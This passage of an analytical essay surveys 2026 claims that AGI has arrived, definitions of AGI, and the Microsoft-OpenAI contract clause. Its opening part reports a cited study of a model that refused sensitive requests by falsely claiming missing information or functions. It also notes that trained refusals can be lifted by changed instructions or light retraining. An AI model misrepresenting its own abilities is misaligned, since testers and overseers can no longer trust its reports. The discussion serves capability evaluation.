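Anthropic can also set Fable 5's classifiers to block requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. In that mode, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 has the strongest cybersecurity skills of any model. A score of zero can therefore mean either that a model lacks an ability or that something prevents it from using that ability.

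*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account of this difference, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By this standard, Fable 5's weights have the capability to hack. Philosophers have proposed a similar analysis of human abilities, but it has well-known problems. For example, a person with a severe phobia of snakes might manage to pick one up if she tried, yet be unable to bring herself to try.

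This problem is harder to avoid when developers have trained a model to refuse, because there is no separate filter to switch off. If different instructions or a little retraining removes the refusal and the model immediately does the task well, it probably already had the ability. If developers first have to train it on thousands of similar tasks, the training may have supplied the ability.

A model's explanation of its refusal is not reliable evidence of what it can do. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a model that handled complex business analysis well but refused some sensitive requests by citing missing information or functions. A tester who believed these explanations would have recorded inabilities that the model may not have had. Developers can make the opposite mistake by blaming poor results on the model's caution,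 so a claim that a system has an ability but refuses to use it also needs a demonstration.

Most definitions of AGI have no explicit rule about refusals, so the answers in this table are inferences from what each one measures:

| Definition | Does a refusal count as an inability? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Yes, if it costs the agent reward | The measure counts the reward an agent would actually collect |
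| Morris and colleagues | No, if the system has shown the ability in a controlled test | Potential counts, and they favor testing dangerous skills in isolation |
| Burnell and colleagues | Probably, for the product tested | They judge the whole system, which would include its filters |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | In the score, yes | An unanswered question earns no marks, even if the ability is there |
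| *ARC-AGI-3*, following Chollet | In the score, yes | Only completed levels count, though the games give little reason to refuse |
| Chen and colleagues | No | People can decline a task without being less intelligent |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, for the work refused | A system does not outperform a person at work it will not do |

Refusals will rarely affect whether a system counts as AGI if it is compared with an educated adult, because few tasks such a person can do involve hacking or dangerous biology. They matter more if the system is compared with specialists, since a security tester or a virologist may do restricted work every day.

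Diverted requests are less of a problem than refusals, because the user still gets an answer. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. A teacher who asked for a worksheet on cell division would probably have received a good one. That counts as a success if we judge Fable 5 as a whole product, but it isn't evidence of what Fable 5's weights can do, because Opus 4.8 wrote the worksheet.

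## Who has declared AGI, and what depended on the word

People who announce that AGI has arrived rarely specify whether they mean a model's weights, the product built around them or a system the public cannot use. At least five people and companies made such announcements in 2026, and most had a commercial interest in the claim. OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive made the two most prominent announcements, both in September, and neither gave a definition.

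### The declarations

In January the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan argued in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (2026) that the key word in the term is "general". Earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo did only the job they were trained for, while language models turned out to have an open-ended range of uses. Sloan dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI researchers showed that GPT-3 could beat specialized models on many language tasks. He admits that the models can't do physical work and fail at many other tasks, but he does not think a system has to do everything to count as general.

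This explains well how language models differ from AlphaGo. But Sloan sets no minimum standard of performance, so his definition puts GPT-3, which often got simple arithmetic wrong, in the same category as GPT-6 Astra.

*2026: This is AGI*, published the same month by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". In its example, a start-up founder asks an agent to find someone to hire. The agent learns little from job titles, so it looks for people who give popular conference talks, checks which of them have a real following online, and searches for signs that they might leave their jobs. After 31 minutes it has one candidate and a draft email. Sequoia is judging whole systems, since it credits harnesses as well as training with keeping agents on track. However, the example doesn't show whether the candidate is any good, and the essay estimates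 that agents could probably work reliably for only about 30 minutes.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that AGI had already arrived. According to R&D World, he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. Nvidia has fewer than 100,000 employees, so his estimate implies that these agents could not replace them.

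Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious that spring and said he was 70 to 80% of the way to thinking AGI had arrived. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, he told reporters that people might look back on it as the first AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but said "I think we're there". OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim that Astra was AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

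In his interview with Stratechery, Brockman called AGI a "blurry thing" and predicted that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting how people will use the word, and he didn't commit to the model having any particular ability.

Three days after the release, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and promised 400,000 more, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day. TechSpot (2026) wrote that Huang sounded like he was just trying to sell more chips.

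The research and advisory firm Forrester also declared AGI in September, but it had published its criteria in August 2025, before Astra existed. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It judged Astra strong at building tools and weakest at collaboration. Astra only just passed on learning, because what it learns disappears when the run ends. Forrester concluded that AGI is here but "barely competent".

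Publishing the criteria in advance makes this the most careful of the claims, but the criteria are inconsistent. Forrester's definition of AGI includes autonomy and working across domains, yet its first stage of AGI only requires a system to work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision.

| Claimant | Date in 2026 | Definition | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan | January | A model with a very wide range of uses | None apparent |
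| Sequoia Capital | January | "The ability to figure things out" | Invests in start-ups |
| Huang | March | An agent that can create a billion-dollar app, even a short-lived one | Sells AI chips |
| Brockman | September 3 | None | Sells access to Astra |
| Huang | September 6 | None | Sells AI chips, including those used to train Astra |
| Forrester | September | Autonomous software that learns, collaborates and builds tools | Sells advice on AI |

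A claim that a system is AGI can be true even if the person making it has a stake in the answer. But that stake is a reason to ask how they define AGI, especially if they profit when people believe the claim.

### The refusals

Some people declined to call Astra AGI but did not deny that it was. Mike Knoop of ARC Prize said the evidence was lacking, even though Astra had a near-perfect score on the foundation's puzzle games in one harness. Live Science reports that the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

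Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years". Todd takes this to mean it had not yet arrived. Hassabis spoke months before Astra's release, and his company competes with OpenAI, so he has little reason to endorse OpenAI's claims.

Todd agrees with him for his own reasons. Early in 2026, models were still worse than almost all people at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as hiring a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They were also bad at handling scammers and at judging how confident to be. Another of his examples, that frontier models could not finish a Pokémon game, is already out of date.

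The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT 6* (2026). He called the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". That is a fair criticism of Huang's post, but it doesn't show that Astra falls short of AGI. Marcus makes a more substantial objection in Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to the argument in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. The three argue that high benchmark scores are not the same as flexibility in the real world.

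In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), two Australian researchers gave different reasons for doubting that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Such failures would disprove a claim that Astra matches every human ability, but not a claim that it meets a definition of AGI that allows some weaknesses. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said she does not believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is strictly a reason to withhold judgment, since nobody can show that Astra is or isn't AGI without a stable definition.

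Two of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI before companies adopted it are also unpersuaded. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire Internet first. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says it only does things he could do himself, but faster. If AGI is defined by human ability, this supports Astra's case more than it weakens it. His other complaint, that Astra lacks a creative spark, is a stronger objection.

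In November, Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, and only under a definition limited to intellectual work at a computer.

### Ten tasks and a comparison with older tests

Marcus has a public bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, on what AI will be able to do. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage needs a 10/11 (about 91%) chance of winning to break even.

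Five of the tasks are to follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write short biographies without inventing facts, learn almost any new video game within hours, and write legal briefs without made-up cases. Two others are to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description and to translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three are to write Pulitzer-worthy books, write Oscar-worthy screenplays, and make Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries.

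Brundage wins the bet only if a system can do eight of the ten tasks, so it must do at least one of the three prize-level tasks. Very few people could do any of those three, and perhaps nobody could do eight of the ten. According to the bet's introduction, the criteria came from essays about both AGI and intelligence on par with leading humans. Success at eight tasks would therefore be strong evidence of general intelligence, but failure would be weak evidence against it.

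Marcus thinks Astra meets only one or two of the ten. That count seems a little strict but defensible. Astra has formalized a major proof and learned dozens of unfamiliar games, but these results don't show that it can formalize arbitrary proofs or learn almost any video game.

On September 10, AGI Society compared Astra with a longer list of tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950, and found plenty of direct evidence from recent benchmarks. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems. But even with tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many fields.

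A machine passes the Lovelace Test by producing something that its designers cannot explain through its design. AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for this test, as it did for the Turing test. The Lovelace Test may now be too easy, because developers often cannot explain even the ordinary outputs of a large neural network.

The list also includes Wozniak's coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and the Robot Student Test, in which a robot must complete a university course. AGI Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. Benchmarks with checkable answers are quicker to run than tests involving a job or a degree, which take months or years. The available evidence therefore covers mostly short, well-defined tasks, which are also the kind current models do best.

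### What AGI meant for Microsoft and OpenAI

The word "AGI" also had legal consequences for almost seven years. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Their contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, but required a single "highly autonomous system" instead of "systems".

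VentureBeat reports that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board were to decide when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's license would not cover an AGI system. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's access to new technology by deciding that a system met a vague definition.

A later, undisclosed agreement from 2023 reportedly defined AGI by profit. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but it is a poor substitute, because a narrow system that designed a few extremely successful drugs might reach the threshold.

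The companies changed the terms again in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered those developed after AGI, so Microsoft would lose less from a declaration than before.

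Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put the reported revenue share at roughly 20% and noted that nobody had explained how the panel would work or what definition it would use. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before the announcement.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's license became non-exclusive and still ran through 2032. The announcement did not mention AGI, but Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Brockman confirmed in September that AGI no longer had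 any contractual effect, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler.

| Terms | What depended on AGI | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Microsoft's access to new technology | OpenAI's board |
| October 2025 | Revenue sharing, exclusive rights and access to research | OpenAI, then an expert panel |
| April 2026 | Nothing in the announced terms | Nobody |

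A formal declaration before April could have ended OpenAI's payments, so Microsoft would have had a strong reason to demand proof. By September, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without having to satisfy a panel. The April change also removed OpenAI's contractual reason to claim AGI, so the change doesn't show that he was insincere.

### Who moved the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Musser recalls that AI researchers redrew the boundary between people and machines after advances such as victories at chess and Go, to keep the two apart. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean what he would call superintelligence. Forrester makes a similar charge against Marcus, who helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. That definition uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but Marcus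 answered Huang with the ten tasks.

This charge is only partly fair. Marcus and Brundage published their tasks long before Astra existed, so Marcus did not invent them to exclude it. But he applied the harder of two standards he had publicly supported. Astra might also have failed the easier one, because its weights, like GPT-5's, cannot store new memories during use.

Some requirements for AGI that sound new, such as being able to repair a car, are decades old. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight".

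It can also be reasonable to replace a test after a machine passes it. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, but Deep Blue won without it, so researchers learned that chess was a bad test. Critics have a stronger case if they say in advance what a pass would prove. ARC Prize did this when it launched its puzzle games, warning that a top score would not be proof of AGI.

The evidence that those claiming AGI have lowered the bar is stronger. Huang's short-lived app and Forrester's closely supervised software both fall well short of what most earlier definitions required. Brockman said in the spring that AGI would be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. When he declared the AGI era, Astra still failed more than a quarter of the tasks on a leading test of computer use. It scored 41.4% on the business workflows in AutomationBench.

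TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reports that OpenAI's announcement also did not include one of the company's own benchmarks of economic work. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a version of that kind of test run by Artificial Analysis. Under the charter's economic definition, these results were more relevant to OpenAI's claim than a record score on puzzle games.

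### Whether the dispute is only about a word

The philosopher William James described a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to the opposite side. People who agree on where the man and the squirrel are at every moment can still argue for hours over whether he goes around it, because they use "around" in different senses.

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers offers a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a statement that one accepts and the other rejects, and that is part of what they were originally arguing about. If they cannot find one, the dispute was probably only verbal.

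Sloan and Todd disagree about whether AGI is here, but their dispute about what the models of early 2026 could do is largely over how to use the word. Both think that current models are far more general than earlier AI, and both say that the models still fail at many things people can do. Sloan even accepts most of Chollet's argument about how badly models handled unfamiliar puzzles.

Sloan and Todd seem to disagree about what comes next. Sloan wants to declare AGI partly to end the expectation that utopia is always one more investment away, so that people can look at the technology they already have. Todd worries that declaring it would make people underestimate what is coming. He thinks AI that can do almost everything people do could cause explosive economic growth or leave humans without power, and he gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029. Sloan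 gives no forecast, but they could argue about Todd's without mentioning AGI.

More of the dispute between Brockman and Marcus remains after the ban. Marcus holds that language models often have problems with things unlike what they were trained on. Brockman expects them to handle almost any intellectual task at a computer. The two views lead to different predictions about how an agent will do on an unfamiliar job, and testers can check which is right. Astra's success at new puzzle games counts against a strong version of Marcus's view, while its failures at office workflows show that Brockman's expectation had not yet come true.

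A dispute about a word can still have large consequences. If Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on everything Astra could do but disagreed on whether to call it AGI, that disagreement would have been very expensive under their October 2025 contract.

### Terms that might replace AGI

Todd would ideally replace "AGI" with more precise terms. One option is "automated coder", the forecasting group AI Futures' term for an AI that can do all the coding at a company developing AGI, replacing all its software engineers. This is much easier to check than the charter's definition, because it specifies a job and requires the AI to do all of it. OpenAI's agents did not meet this standard in October 2026, when they completed only a quarter of their tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. But an automated coder could be hopeless at everything else, so the term can replace "AGI" only in discussions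 of how fast AI might improve itself.

Holden Karnofsky's "transformative AI" means AI capable of causing change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term usefully covers a system that is brilliant at science and bad at most other jobs, which could change the world without being general. Its weakness, as Todd says, is that it doesn't specify which abilities would have this effect. Nobody could therefore confidently apply it to a new model on the day of its release.

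Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI". According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, this means a system that is more skilled than the most capable humans and can work by itself for days or weeks. Its developer must also have the resources to run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The number of copies depends on how many chips the developer has, so one company could have powerful AI while another with an identical model does not.

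One of OpenAI's main goals is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist plan to define that term when they reach the goal, so it could lead to the same arguments as "AGI".

So far, people have kept using the term "AGI" despite criticism of it. Todd notes that only about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference, and 10% of the public, seemed to know what the letters stand for, but hardly anyone searches online for the alternative terms.
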